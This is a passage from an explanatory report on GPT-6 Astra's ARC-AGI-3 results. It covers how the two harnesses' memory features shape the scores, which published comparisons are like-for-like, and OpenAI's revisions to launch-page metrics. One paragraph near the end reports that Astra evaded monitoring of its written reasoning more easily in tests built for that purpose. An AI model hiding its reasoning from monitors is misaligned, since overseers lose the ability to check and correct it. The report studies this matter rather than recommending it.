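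This method doesn't show which harness produced the lower figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Claude Haiku 5.5 came out after ARC Prize adopted both harnesses, so the page probably lists their adapter scores too. The figures from before September, such as 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, are Standard scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
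| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | at most 81.2% | 96.4% | at least 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 72.4% (probably) | at most 72.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 10.1% (probably) | at most 10.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 2.8% (probably) | at most 2.8 |

If Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% with the adapter, the adapter can't have added more than 2.8 points. By the same reasoning, Grok 4.7 can't have gained more than about 10. Astra gained 37, so the benefit of the adapter depends heavily on the model. These limits would not hold if ARC Prize tested Haiku and Grok only in the Standard harness.

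Weak models gain little, probably because the adapter only stores and condenses reasoning that the model has to produce. If a model never works out what the controls do, the adapter just preserves its confused reasoning.

The gain also varies among the strongest models. With the adapter, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 score nearly the same, but in the Standard harness Fable is 31 points ahead. The difference between their gains is more than three times its largest likely standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

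Differences in note-taking could explain why some models gain more than others. ARC Prize observed in June that GPT and Gemini models put little more than an action in their visible replies, so they would lose most of their thinking in the Standard harness. The Gemini model and the two Astra models in the table do gain more than Fable. But the adapter uses each provider's own features, so Google's and Anthropic's versions are different software, which may cause some of the variation.

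The gain therefore seems to be small for models that can't work out the games and for models that already take good notes. It's largest for models that understand the games but don't write down what they learn in their hidden reasoning.

Scores also differ widely between models in the same harness. In July, ARC Prize measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which it tested only at high effort because it had little time. By December, Fable 5.2, from the same company, had reached 81.2% in the Standard harness. That 51-point rise is larger than Astra's gain from the adapter.

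Scores rose similarly with the context features on. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% in July, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4% at the end of September, though on the withheld games. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much as Astra, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists two adapter scores on the public games that appear to contradict all this but are probably mistakes: 99.99% for GPT-5.5 and about 99.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the withheld games in the Standard harness, so 99.99% would be an enormous gain for a weak model. Banwait marks both scores as self-reported, ARC Prize lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35%, and OpenAI's launch post gave 99.99% as Astra's score.

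Weak models may still gain a lot from other kinds of software. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. According to Banwait, competition entries have to fit on a single graphics card, so their models are much smaller than Astra. But entrants can also train their models for the task, so the 72.56% isn't due to the harness alone either.

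### Reading the grid

Banwait argues that how well a model does on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. A person looking at a coloured board sees walls, corridors and objects at once, while a model that receives the board as 4,096 numbers has to work out which cells touch and which belong together.

To test this, Banwait had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of ls20 with the same prompt but four ways of presenting the board:

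| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| Grid as numbers | 200 to 300, level not completed |
| Picture | 12 to 24 |
| Picture and a description of its structure | 12 |
| Picture, description and the ability to run code | 6 |

The human baseline is about 10 actions. This is a striking difference, but it comes from one trial on one level, as Banwait acknowledges.

In a second test, on a harder level of ls20, the model ran out of actions when it had only screenshots, but won in 6 actions when it also had a briefing. The briefing explained the game's mechanics as well as what the objects were, so it gave away much of what a player is supposed to discover. The result shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but not that misreading the board had kept it from learning them.

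A larger test comes from Banwait's own agent, Sarbloh, which runs an openly available model and can add an automatic description of the board's geometry and objects. On the public games, its efficiency score from a single pass was 59.4% without the description and 63.5% with it. This gain of about 4 points is much smaller than the ls20 trial would suggest, perhaps because Sarbloh can also write programs to analyse the grid.

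Perception alone can't explain Astra's gap, since both harnesses present the grids as text. Astra scored 99.9% from text grids, so it can evidently read them well enough to win.

Perception could still make the gap larger. A model uses its hidden reasoning to work out which cells form a wall and which form a key, so in the Standard harness it may have to do this again on every move. The harder the text grids are to read, the more reasoning this would take. Such repetition would fit OpenAI's finding that Sol thought less per move once it kept its reasoning.

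A tester could check this by running Astra in both harnesses with pictures instead of text. If the gap shrank, part of it came from Astra having to reread the grids. If it stayed the same, the gap more likely came from Astra losing its rules and plans.

For Sol, the format mattered at least as much as memory. Han and colleagues raised Sol's public score to 47.3% in ARC Prize's setup by switching to pictures, compared with 38.3% with text and OpenAI's memory features. According to Particle News, ARC Prize's maintainers said around the benchmark's launch that the input format wasn't the limiting factor. Sol's result suggests that the format did limit some models, although pictures also leave more room for past moves.

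### Training on similar games

Astra might also have done well because OpenAI trained it on games like these. Anyone can study the public games and write more in the same style. Neither OpenAI's July post nor ARC Prize's post on Astra discusses whether OpenAI did this.

Astra's other results give some reason to suspect that it was trained on similar games. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model on long-context reasoning. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and in the scores it published in late September, Astra is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Training on similar games might produce a modest general improvement alongside a 55-point rise on ARC-AGI-3. But better note-taking could produce the same pattern, because it matters a great deal in the Standard harness and may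 hardly matter on most other tests.

Astra had the same training in both runs, so training alone can't explain the 37-point gap. If Astra had been trained on similar games, that would help explain why both scores were high, and the credit would go to the model.

OpenAI's account of how it trains its models suggests that training made Astra better suited to the adapter. If it did, part of the gap comes from the fit between the weights and the software, and it would make no sense to assign that part to either one alone.

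Comparing the harnesses on a very different long task, such as a negotiation or a laboratory simulation, would help explain the gap. If Astra showed a similar gap there, practice on puzzle games couldn't be the main reason for it. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 also show gaps, so the explanation can't be something only OpenAI did.

### The ceiling on scores

Game scores can't exceed 100%, so Astra, which scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, could gain at most 37.3 points. It gained 37.2 with the adapter. The 100% limit can't have created this gap, but it may have made it smaller. The gap might be larger on harder games, where Astra would still lose some points even with the adapter.

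The ceiling also makes it hard to say whether Astra gained more from the features than Sol did:

| Measure of the gain | Sol, public games | Astra, withheld games |
|---|---|---|
| Points added | 25.0 | 37.2 |
| Score multiplied by | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Share of the missing points recovered | 29% | 99.7% |

Astra gained more points than Sol and closed a far larger share of its gap to 100%, but Sol's score grew by a larger factor. Astra's score couldn't have grown 2.9 times, as Sol's did, because that would have put it above 180%. No single measure is the correct one, so anyone who claims that the features "help strong models more" should say which measure they are using.

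Near the ceiling, the order of the changes matters even more. GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in the Standard harness but by only 0.1 with the adapter. Switching to both the newer model and the adapter adds 37.3 points. The model gets 20% of the credit for that gain if it changes first, but only 0.3% if the harness does. The newer model may be just as much of an improvement with the adapter, but these games are too easy to show it.

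### A player who forgets every thought

Suppose a woman tries the games at ARC Prize's test centre and forgets her thoughts after each move. She can still see the last few dozen boards, the moves she made and anything she wrote beside them. On one move she works out that a red block will trap her if she goes right, and she writes only "left". On the next move she sees the note but doesn't know why she wrote it. She scores 62.7%. Then a doctor gives her a treatment that lets her keep her thoughts, and she scores 99.9% on the same kind of games.

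The treatment clearly caused the improvement, but few people would say it solved the games, because it contains no information about them and wouldn't help a patient who never worked out the rules. Likewise, the adapter could have caused Astra's improvement without solving the games itself.

The woman's treatment restores something she used to have, whereas a language model never had a memory between requests. The adapter could therefore be seen as an added aid, like a notebook that fills itself in. But the Standard harness also supplies an aid, its record of recent grids and replies, so this difference is no reason to credit one score to the model and the other to the software.

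Comparing two models makes it harder to divide the gap between harness and model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon both score about 97% with the harness, but without it Fable scores about 81% and Argon about 50%. The harness helps Argon much more, partly because of differences between the models themselves. A model that already writes excellent notes gains less from the harness than one that writes almost none.

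Changing the harness caused Astra's 37-point gap, but the size of the gap also depended on the model. A model that took better notes would have had a smaller gap between the same two harnesses. ARC Prize deliberately lets the model choose what to keep in its notes, so the Standard harness score partly measures this skill.

### A feature that moves into the provider's API

The line between model and harness can also move without any change in how the games are played. Suppose a summary of old moves reaches a model in four successive ways:

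1. A developer's own program asks the model for the summary and puts it in the next request.
2. The provider offers the same summary as an option in its API.
3. The provider switches the option on by default.
4. The provider removes the option to switch it off.

If the summaries are identical, the model receives the same text each time and plays just as well. But someone who counts only the developer's software as the harness would credit the harness in the first case and the model in the last, even though changing who runs the summarising program has no effect on the play.

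Something like this has already happened with retained reasoning, which OpenAI made the default in its newer API with GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize told OpenAI during the July dispute over Sol's score that its official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings. But if one company's API keeps reasoning by default and another's drops it, a tester who uses no special settings may still give one model more memory than the other.

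TNW contrasts the "assembled system" that scored 99.9% with the model that OpenAI sells. But OpenAI's customers pay for a service that runs the model, not for its weights, and that service includes both of the adapter's features.

"The model" can consistently mean either the weights alone or the service that OpenAI sells. If it means the weights, retained reasoning and compaction are part of the harness, even when they run on OpenAI's servers, and so is the Standard harness's record of grids and notes. No score, including the 62.7%, comes from the model alone under that definition. If it means the service, the features behind the 99.9% are part of the model, and the Standard harness tests the model without them. Neither definition supports treating the 62.7% as the model's score and the 99.9% as the harness's.

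## Which published scores can be compared

Two ARC-AGI-3 scores give a like-for-like comparison of models if they meet four conditions:

1. Both models played the same set of games.
2. Both models used the same harness.
3. The testers declared the reasoning effort behind each score.
4. The same version of the scoring rule applied to both.

The effort settings don't have to match, because companies define them differently, and "high" may mean very different amounts of reasoning for a Claude model and a GPT model. But readers need to know which setting produced a score, and whether that setting was the only one tested or the best-scoring of several.

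The scoring version matters because ARC Prize changed the rule on 14 April 2026. If the second-best player finished a level in 10 actions, the median player took 14, and an agent took 20, the agent would score (10/20)² = 25% under the old rule and (14/20)² = 49% under the new one. The old rule also capped each level at 100%, so an agent couldn't make up for a slow level with a fast one. Astra would probably have scored a little less than 99.9% under the old rule.

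ARC Prize also changed the Standard harness at the start of June, rewriting its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. If one model was tested before the change and another after it, the prompt may account for part of the difference between their scores. Sol's July score and Astra's September scores both come after the changes to the prompt and the scoring rule.

### Testing the published comparisons

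| Comparison | Same games? | Same harness? | Effort | Same scoring rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 99.9%, Sol 7.8% | Yes | No | High; best at any effort | Yes |
| Sol 38.3%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% | No | No | Max; high | Yes |
| Astra 62.7%, Sol 7.8% | Yes | Yes | Max; best at any effort | Yes |
| Astra 62.7%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% | Yes | Yes | Max; high | Yes |

Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% both come from the withheld games, but Astra ran with the Provider Adapter and Sol ran with the Standard harness. The 92-point difference therefore reflects both the improvement in the model and the effect of the adapter.

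The Decoder's July headline about OpenAI's claim to have beaten Opus 5 was based on Sol's score of 38.3% and Opus 5's score of 30.2%. Sol played the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, while Opus 5 played the withheld games without either feature in ARC Prize's official test. When both models played the withheld games in the Standard harness, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize also found that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

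The comparison between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8% meets all four conditions. Astra also leads whichever effort settings are compared, because its lowest score in the Standard harness, 17.5%, is more than twice Sol's best.

Astra's score can also be compared with Opus 5's, but the size of Astra's lead is less certain. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort, where Astra scored 54.8%. Astra leads by 25 points with both models at high effort and by 33 points with Astra at max, but Opus 5 might also have scored more at max. The July dispute over interfaces adds another doubt. If Anthropic's interface kept some reasoning that OpenAI's older one dropped, Opus 5 had more memory than the GPT models in nominally the same harness.

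Scores from the Provider Adapter are harder to compare across companies because the adapter uses different features for each one. François Chollet called this "a potential parity issue", though he accepted the use of such features. Two adapter scores can show which company's model and service perform better together. ARC Prize recommends the Standard harness for comparing the models themselves.

ARC Prize's results page lists Sol's 7.78% and Astra's 99.95% in the same column with no harness labels, so readers can easily compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. For some entries, the date doesn't identify the harness either. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a score of 35.00% dated 2 September, the same date as Astra's entry and a day before ARC Prize announced that it would report both harnesses, so that score could come from either one.

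### Are the public games easier or harder?

The April paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the Semi-Private set. Neither document gives scores to support its description.

The paper and the policy could both be correct. The paper's "private set" includes the 55 games reserved for the competition as well as the 55 Semi-Private ones, so the competition games might be hard enough to raise the set's average difficulty. Or the paper may describe what the designers intended, while the policy describes what they found after models had played the games.

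In the Standard harness, Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public games. This seems to support the paper, but the difference could easily be luck. With only 25 and 55 games, its standard deviation could be as high as 7.7 points by the formula used earlier.

A model could do better on one set than on the other even if the two were equally hard on average, because ARC Prize designed the private games to share few mechanics with the public ones. Faisal reports that a prize-winning entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the entrant's leaderboard score.

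ARC Prize's rules for outside submissions suggest how much scores on the two sets can differ. ARC Prize accepts a new score if the public and Semi-Private results are in "good agreement", which for ARC-AGI-3 means within 15 percentage points. The limit was 10 points for the first ARC-AGI benchmark and 3 for the second. Under the 15-point limit, Sol's 38.3% on the public games would agree with any Semi-Private score from 23.3% to 53.3%. Opus 5's 30.2% is inside that range, so Sol's 8-point lead doesn't show which model was better, even ignoring the different harnesses.

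A much larger difference can still show which system is ahead, but not by how much. Comparisons across sets are of little use near the top of the scale. Strands's 99.95% and NVIDIA's 100% with Opus 5 are public scores from harnesses with code tools, so they don't show that Opus 5 is as good as Astra at these games.

Anyone who builds or trains a system can also access the public games, so ARC Prize wrote in April that it would never put public scores on its official leaderboard.

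The uncertainty also affects how ARC Prize looks for leaks. Its policy is to treat a narrowing gap between public and Semi-Private scores as a possible sign that the Semi-Private games have leaked. That works if public scores are normally higher. But if Semi-Private scores are normally higher, as ARC Prize expects for ARC-AGI-3 in the same policy, a leak would raise them further and widen the gap.

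### How OpenAI and the press presented the scores

OpenAI's launch page lists Astra's 99.9%, Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% in one row. In a footnote on Astra's score, OpenAI says that its "responses API harness" changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The footnote doesn't name the settings or mention Astra's 62.7% score, or that the other two models' scores come from a different harness. The page's introduction also gives the 99.9% without the footnote.

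The page may once have included a fuller warning. On the forum Hacker News, the user intenex attributed to it an estimate that Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" with the same harness. The footnote in copies of the page from 5 and 10 September doesn't contain that estimate. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI published a fairer comparison, 99.9% against about 30%, and then removed it. The estimate is plausible, since Sol scored 38.3% with those features on the public games.

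TNW (2026) reported the 99.9% in its launch coverage, and TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* described Astra as reaching human parity on novel problem-solving. TNW later corrected both articles in its piece on the harnesses, where it acknowledged that it had compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and that the claim of human parity had the same basis.

Other outlets gave both scores from the start. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower score on launch day and explained what the adapter did. In late October, the news site EconoTimes also pointed out that the two runs used different effort settings.

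Several accounts combine results from two of the adapter runs. OpenAI's page and the EconoTimes article both report the 99.9% score alongside the finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 99.9% comes from the high-effort run, but the 96% comes from the max-effort run, which scored 98.6%. Buntz correctly attributes the 96% to a max-effort run.

### Other figures for the same model

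Several other figures for Astra's score are in circulation:

| Figure | Where it appeared | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | Fortune | The 62.7%, rounded |
| 66% | A post by Chollet, according to TNW | Unknown |
| 98.6% | OpenAI's draft announcement | Provider Adapter at max effort |
| 99.95% | ARC Prize's results page | Probably the 99.9% run, to two decimals |
| 99.99% | OpenAI's live page, according to Fortune | Unknown |

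OpenAI says on its page that it reports the best score at any effort level, and Astra's best adapter score came at high effort, not max. The draft probably gave the max-effort score of 98.6% by default, and OpenAI then replaced it with the higher score of 99.9%.

The 99.95% and 99.9% scores are consistent if ARC Prize cut off the second decimal instead of rounding, or if the exact score was just under 99.95%. Strands's 99.95% with Opus 5 is an unrelated result.

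No run in ARC Prize's table scored 99.99% or 66%. The copies of OpenAI's page from 5 and 10 September show 99.9%, so the 99.99% figure either appeared there only briefly or was a reporting error. Chollet's 66% might come from a preliminary result or be a mistake. TNW treats ARC Prize's table as the primary record, which seems right because the table lists each run's harness, effort and cost.

### OpenAI's changes after the launch

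OpenAI also changed other scores on its launch page after publishing it. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared copies of the page saved by the Internet Archive. OpenAI first published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, then took it down. It told Fortune that it couldn't disclose why, but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark scores. When the page came back that afternoon, five metrics had changed.

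| Metric | First version | After republication | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Recent ExploitBench, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
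| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

FrontierMath is a mathematics test, and the ExploitBench in the table is OpenAI's own test of attacks on recently discovered software flaws. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score was 83% when Forlini's article came out on 4 September, so the score changed at least three times in two days.

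OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said the changes were fixes to make the numbers its best estimates. Noise could explain even the 10-point drop in Fable 5.1's mathematics score. The percentages fit a test of 41 problems, on which the drop from 87.8% to 78% would be a difference of four correct answers, from 36 to 32. But noise doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced one result with another and then went back to the first.

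OpenAI also gave two explanations for Sol's ExploitBench score. It told Fortune that it might restore the 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy, which would make 11.5% too high. By 5 September it had restored the 5.5%, but a footnote attributed that score to a limit on the number of turns. Customers using max effort wouldn't face that limit, so by this explanation 5.5% is too low.

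Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspect "benchmaxxing", rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They told Fortune that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also criticised the *system card*, OpenAI's technical report on the model, for leaving out even the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't work out how much of the change from 4.2% to 2% could be noise.

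Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes. The model version, settings, harness and grading often change until the last days before a launch, and each can affect a score. Chen would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a result.

The later copies of the page fit Chen's account somewhat better. By 5 September, OpenAI had reversed the changes to the hallucination and FrontierMath scores, which had made Astra look better. The remaining changes raised Astra by 0.2 points and Anthropic's models by 1.5 and 1.9 points. A company trying only to maximise its advantage would have had little reason to do this. But many readers saw the more flattering numbers on launch day, and OpenAI reversed the changes only after Fortune had started asking about them.

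## What each score is evidence for

ARC Prize published both scores because it uses them to answer different questions. It uses the Standard harness to see "how models compare under the same minimal, provider-neutral interface", and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with access to "the context-management features its provider designed for it".

Astra's 62.7% is evidence of how it compares with other models on the Standard harness, but only when read next to another Standard score, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% is evidence of how well Astra plays these games with the features of the service it runs on, which can be judged without any other score.

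Both scores have also come up in arguments about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and just as efficiently.

### Playing from notes alone

ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. It argues that this harness provides all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide only what to keep in its notes.

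The harness shows the model everything once but soon drops most of it. A high score therefore requires both good play and good note-taking. A low score could result from poor play, poor note-taking or both.

The human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered their private thoughts from one move to the next without effort. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to give people and AI systems the same procedure, so that no test-taker benefits from extra information or context. The Standard harness gives the model one advantage over human memory, since the model can see dozens of past grids exactly. But the Provider Adapter comes much closer than the Standard harness to letting the model keep its thoughts as the testers did.

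ARC Prize could reply that a general intelligence should adapt to a poor memory. A person who kept forgetting would learn to write things down, and since June the prompt has included an invitation for models to do the same. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the same harness, which supports this reply by showing that a model can play much better than Astra did under these conditions.

A score close to 100% with so little help would be strong evidence of general ability. A lower score is weaker evidence of inability, because a model that understands a game can still score badly if it keeps poor notes. Astra's missing 37 points could have meant that it couldn't work out many of the games, but the adapter runs show that it could work out nearly all of them.

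### The same interface for every model

According to OpenAI, ARC Prize chose a generic harness because it thought this would make models' weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer.

ARC Prize refers to its "stateless-client philosophy", meaning that the testing software keeps nothing for the model between requests. This worked well for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where a model receives a puzzle and returns an answer grid, so it has no earlier moves to remember. ARC-AGI-3 games can take hundreds of requests, so what the software keeps between them has a large effect on the score.

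The same interface can still favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on reasoning that stays in the conversation, but the Standard harness removes that reasoning. A model trained to explain its reasoning in its visible replies would lose less.

The choice of interface changes which model scores higher. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra by 18.5 points in the Standard harness, but Astra leads by 2.2 points with the Provider Adapter. Although Astra's lead could be luck, Fable's large lead has still disappeared. We therefore can't say which model is better at these games without specifying the interface.

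It's hard to see what a neutral interface would look like. If a tester gives each model the setup it was trained with, the models play under different conditions, but a single shared setup will suit some models' training better than others'.

The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models. Its ranking is probably the more relevant one for developers who write their own software to work with any company's models and exchange only visible text with them. ARC Prize also controls this harness, so it can keep conditions consistent across models, but it doesn't control providers' features.

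### Human engineering in the score

ARC Prize also worried that a score might reflect the intelligence of the people who built the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of overfitting. *Task-specific overfitting* happens when a system's builders know the games they will test it on. *Domain-specific overfitting* happens when they prepare it for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on imitations or writing strategies into its harness. ARC Prize's concern grew when it tested tailored harnesses before launch and found that the same harness greatly improved results on one game but did not help on another.

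Provider features also contain human engineering. OpenAI's staff designed the compaction process and may have written instructions about what a summary should include. An instruction to record every failed attempt, for example, would be human advice about how to handle a long task.

But such advice would be just as useful for debugging a program, so it isn't overfitting of either kind. People also engineered the Standard harness. They chose its text format and length limit, and they wrote the invitation to take notes.

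The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will move into providers' own systems. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to the paper, this began as outside software around OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model.

The Standard harness lets Astra reason on every move, which was once a harness technique, and then discards the reasoning. This rule is easier to defend as a way to keep scores comparable than as an objection to human engineering. All the leading companies' models can reason before they reply, but the companies store that reasoning in different ways. If ARC Prize objected to human engineering, it would also have reason to exclude the reasoning itself.

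### The case for provider features

OpenAI recommends comparing models with tests that use retained reasoning and compaction, because these settings best match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex. It adds that its models had also scored poorly on at least one earlier public benchmark because a generic harness dropped their reasoning.

The two features are general-purpose, and an ARC Prize rule makes it less likely that a provider would tailor them to the benchmark. ARC Prize tests commercial models only from providers whose API earns more than $10 million a month, reasoning that paying customers push a company to make generally useful products. A provider that tuned its compaction for puzzle games and made it worse for programming would probably lose business. The rule does less to prevent tuning that helps with puzzles and does no harm elsewhere.

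Any API customer can use the features, so 99.9% is a better guide than 62.7% to what a developer can get from Astra on similar tasks. A developer still using the older Chat Completions interface has a setup closer to the Standard harness.

But OpenAI's comparison with real products is only partly right. In Codex, Astra can run code and save files, which it couldn't do in either official run. Codex was also moving away from ordinary compaction when Astra came out. OpenAI acknowledged on its launch page that each compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. It introduced an experimental setting that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills and search the earlier windows. OpenAI planned to make this the default for Astra in Codex within weeks.

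This makes adapter scores harder to compare over time. If OpenAI makes searchable history part of its API and ARC Prize adopts it, "provider features" will no longer mean what it meant in September. A newer model could then score higher because its memory system improved, even if the model itself did not.

### Reasoning that testers can't read

Because ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries forward, its recordings may not show why Astra made a move.

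Hiding the model's reasoning doesn't make the score less accurate. ARC Prize counts actions and completed levels, and the replays show both. ARC Prize couldn't read the human testers' thoughts either, and nobody considers their results invalid because of that. The reasoning matters when researchers want to know how a model succeeded.

Readable reasoning can reveal signs of what a model was trained on. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the model's reasoning used the correct colour names for the numbers in the puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. If Astra recognised a type of game from its training, its reasoning might contain a similar clue, but outsiders couldn't look for it because the reasoning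 is private.

Astra's reasoning might be less informative than Sol's even if ARC Prize could read it. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. According to OpenAI, this is because Astra has more control over what it writes on simple tasks and can solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

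At the launch briefing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would need better ways to monitor such models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he suggested getting models to write down more of their reasoning and monitoring their *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it runs. Both methods could help OpenAI, but outside testers would still depend on what the company chose to share.

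### From one official score to two

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it planned to use no harness for its official scores. By "harness", it meant software that gave a model extra help, beyond the minimal software that ran the games. In the April version of its paper, it explained that future AGI systems "will not need task-specific external handholding". It created a separate community leaderboard for scores with harnesses, and warned readers not to treat those scores as evidence of progress towards AGI.

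This policy left it unclear whether provider features were allowed. ARC Prize said it would test systems that ran behind a general-purpose API and hadn't been specially prepared for the benchmark, and Astra with the Provider Adapter fits that description. But ARC Prize also wanted the same conditions for every model, which isn't possible with the adapter.

ARC Prize had to address this question in July, when OpenAI published Sol's score of 38.3%. It defended its standardised approach, but its co-founder François Chollet set out criteria that would allow OpenAI's settings. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings, provided that nobody had designed them for the benchmark and every customer could use them.

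Some setups are easy to classify by this rule, but others are not:

| Setup | Made for the benchmark, or contains knowledge of it? | A setting open to all API users? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that replays human moves | Yes | No | No |
| PRO-LONG, with its advice about levels and timers | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA's AVO, first used to speed up GPU code | Mostly no | No | Unclear |
| Astra's searchable history in Codex | No | Not at launch | Not yet |
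| Retained reasoning and compaction | No | Yes | Yes |

AVO is the hardest case because it's a general-purpose system, so Chollet's reason for banning custom harnesses hardly applies to it, but it isn't an API setting either. If an AI company bought AVO and offered it as an option in its API, the rule would probably allow it, even with the software unchanged. This favours companies that run both a model and an API over outside developers whose systems are just as general.

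Chollet accepted that testing each provider with different settings puts them on unequal terms, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder took his reply as a concession that Sol's official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet also said that ARC Prize and OpenAI had often discussed how to test the company's models, especially with compaction.

Readers who know the settings can see that the conditions differed, but not how much the difference affected the scores. If Google's memory features lost more detail than OpenAI's, a lower Gemini score could be due to the features, the model or both. ARC Prize also met Chollet's condition only in part, because its September post gives the reasoning effort and cost of every Astra run but not the length at which compaction began.

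ARC Prize could reduce the parity problem by building one memory system and giving it to every model. Testers could also read what it stored. But no company would have trained its models to use that system, so this would bring back one of OpenAI's main objections to the Standard harness.

In September, ARC Prize decided to report both scores. Its current policy is that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and that it will label their results separately. It still bans specially prepared systems and keeps tools off by default. The main change is that a provider's own memory features can now count towards an official result.

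ARC Prize changed its rules five weeks after a company complained about a low score, which someone could object to. Its policy bars sponsors from influencing its methods, and an academic panel reviews those methods. ARC Prize also kept the Standard score and gave other companies' models an adapter too, so OpenAI didn't receive a special exemption. OpenAI's models did gain more from the adapter than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 did.

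### The claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios, he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a passage from The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once triggered clauses in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but he said it no longer did.

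Brockman's main argument was about computer use. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports his view that AI had long depended on people writing a separate connector for every program. Astra can instead operate software through the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person does. The 99.9% score played a smaller role in Brockman's case than TNW suggested when it wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era on the strength of that result. He did post on the same day that ARC-AGI-3 "is now saturated", meaning that models score too high for the test to separate them.

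Astra's published results on computer use, the ability Brockman emphasised most, are less striking than the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks in ordinary software, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, having said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open whether Astra might be. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised the model on OpenAI's launch page for "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", a claim that does not extend to human parity in general.

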